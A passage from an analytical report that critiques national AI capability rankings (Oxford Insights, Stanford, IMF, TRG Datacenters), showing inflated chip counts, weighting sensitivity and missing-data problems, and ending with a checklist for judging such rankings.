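| France | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.011 |

The order of the last four means little, because their estimates use the same guessed chip stock and differ only in the number of first authors. The gap between them and the United States is much more informative. France scores 80% as high as the United States on the two Oxford Insights pillars, but only about 1% as high on chips and staff. The infrastructure pillar also covers data quality and general technical infrastructure, on which a rich country can do well with hardly any AI chips. Rankings like these can therefore put states in a plausible order without showing that one is a hundred times ahead of another.

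### The 2025 data-centre ranking

A ranking that counts chips can be worse than one that doesn't if it counts the wrong chips. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) ranked countries by total computing power, using 746 clusters from Epoch AI's list. It put the UAE second and China seventh, behind India. Voronoi (2025) repeated the figures and published the number of chips in each country.

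The last column below gives the working stocks estimated in earlier sections. These estimates are for the end of 2025 for the United States and China and late 2026 for the others, after the ranking came out.

| State | H100e in the ranking | Chips in the ranking | H100e per chip | Estimated working stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 5.7 million | 7 | 14.4 million |
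| UAE | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 | Under 100,000 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 | Under 100,000 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 20,000 | About 250 | 130,000 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 | 130,000 |
| China | 0.4 million | 629,000 | 0.6 | 2.0 million |

The fourth column shows an error. Nvidia's B300, its strongest chip in 2025, equals about 3.8 H100s, so no country could have averaged 123 per chip. The ten countries in the ranking also total about 79 million H100e, far more than Epoch AI's estimates for the whole world. Its January 2026 estimate was just over 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million.

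TRG Datacenters' article does not say whether the company removed planned clusters, but the figures strongly suggest that it left them in. The article gives the UAE 6.4 GW of AI power capacity, although the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were still unfinished in late 2026. Some announced sites on Epoch AI's list have an estimated size but no chip count, which would explain how the article could count 188,000 chips as 23 million H100e. If TRG Datacenters also included the rumoured Meta campus, it would account for half of the American total.

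Counting planned sites inflates the Gulf figures, while secrecy lowers China's. Epoch AI's own count from the list gave China 15% of the computing power, against 0.5% in this ranking. Because the errors run in both directions, an analyst could not correct them by dividing every figure by five.

The ranking implies absurd breakout times. If each country ran all the chips the ranking lists for it at 30% utilisation, the UAE could finish a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about eight days, while China would need 16 months.

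Voronoi introduced a unit error, equating 79 million H100e with 79 exaflops. At about one petaflop per H100, the correct figure is 79,000 exaflops.

### Changing the weights

Statisticians test a composite index, a score that combines many indicators, by changing the choices behind it to see whether the results hold. The simplest test is to change the weights. Stanford's tool lets users do this with sliders, which is one reason it is more useful than a fixed ranking. Alternatives to weights set by expert judgement include equal weights and principal component analysis, a statistical method that derives weights from how the indicators vary together. The IMF tried that method and got results equivalent to its simple average. This shows only that the index is stable, and neither method makes up for its lack of an indicator for chips.

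China's place in the Oxford Insights index is much less stable. A plain average of the six pillars gives the two relevant ones a third of the weight, and China would overtake France only if they had at least 72%. In Stanford's 2023 results, only nine points separate third place from tenth, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in weighting can reorder the countries in the middle. It would take a much larger change to reverse the order of the United States and China, which are 30 points apart.

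### Replacing the average

Another test is to replace the average of the pillar scores with their product or minimum. On all six Oxford Insights pillars, China would be 12th by the average, 13th by the product and 27th by the minimum. It falls that far because its lowest score, 49, is for the use of AI in public services, which doesn't affect a training run. With only the two relevant pillars, it comes second on all three formulas. An analyst should therefore remove irrelevant indicators before trying a stricter formula, or a state will rank lower because of a weakness that doesn't matter for training.

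An overall rank can also hide a relevant weakness. Taiwan is 16th overall in the Observer's index, but seventh for infrastructure and 33rd for talent. A Taiwanese official told reporters that talent, a shortage of AI businesses and limited development capacity kept the island out of the top ten.

### Handling missing data

Stanford replaces a missing value with the median of the other countries' values for that year. The IMF does not score an economy that has less than a quarter of the data for any one dimension. Taiwan has no IMF score for that reason, and it is not among Stanford's 36 countries.

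Missing data matters for China's score in Stanford's figures. About 10% of the total comes from LinkedIn data, which covered only 69% of the countries in 2023. China is probably one of those missing, since LinkedIn closed its last Chinese job app that year. An analyst can test the effect by giving the missing indicators the worst possible values and then the best. China's score of 40.17 could move by at most about 10.5 points either way, to between 29.7 and 50.7, so China would still rank second, below the US at 70.06 and above the UK at 27.21.

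An undercount is harder to handle than a missing value because it looks like real data. Chinese supercomputer centres have largely stopped submitting machines to the Top500 list, so the two indicators based on it, worth 8.8% of Stanford's total, probably make China look weaker than it is. Filling in missing values does not correct this, so the analyst needs another source for the unlisted machines. Iida and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, judging that limited access to Chinese data makes China look further behind the United States than it is.

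Simple mistakes can also change countries' ranks. Oxford Insights published incorrect scores in December 2025 and corrected them in January 2026. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the first version, which ranked China sixth, South Korea eighth and Taiwan 26th. The corrected version ranks them eighth, fifth and 31st.

### A checklist for any national ranking

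Before using a ranking to check a breakout estimate, an analyst can ask:

- Does it count AI chips, or only things that tend to accompany them, such as papers and investment?
- Does it use national totals? On Stanford's per-person version, Luxembourg comes first and the United States third, but a training run needs a large total.
- Do the chip figures cover only working sites, on a stated date?
- Do the national figures add up to less than an independent estimate for the world?
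- Are the chips, computing power and electricity consistent with one another? For chips sold up to 2025, more than about four H100e per chip is a warning sign, as is much less than 1 GW per million H100e.
- Has the publisher released the weights and raw data, so that a reader can drop indicators such as legislation and public opinion?
- Does a state keep its place when the weights, the formula and the treatment of missing data change?
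- How does the ranking treat Taiwan, and what does it use where Chinese data are missing or incomplete?
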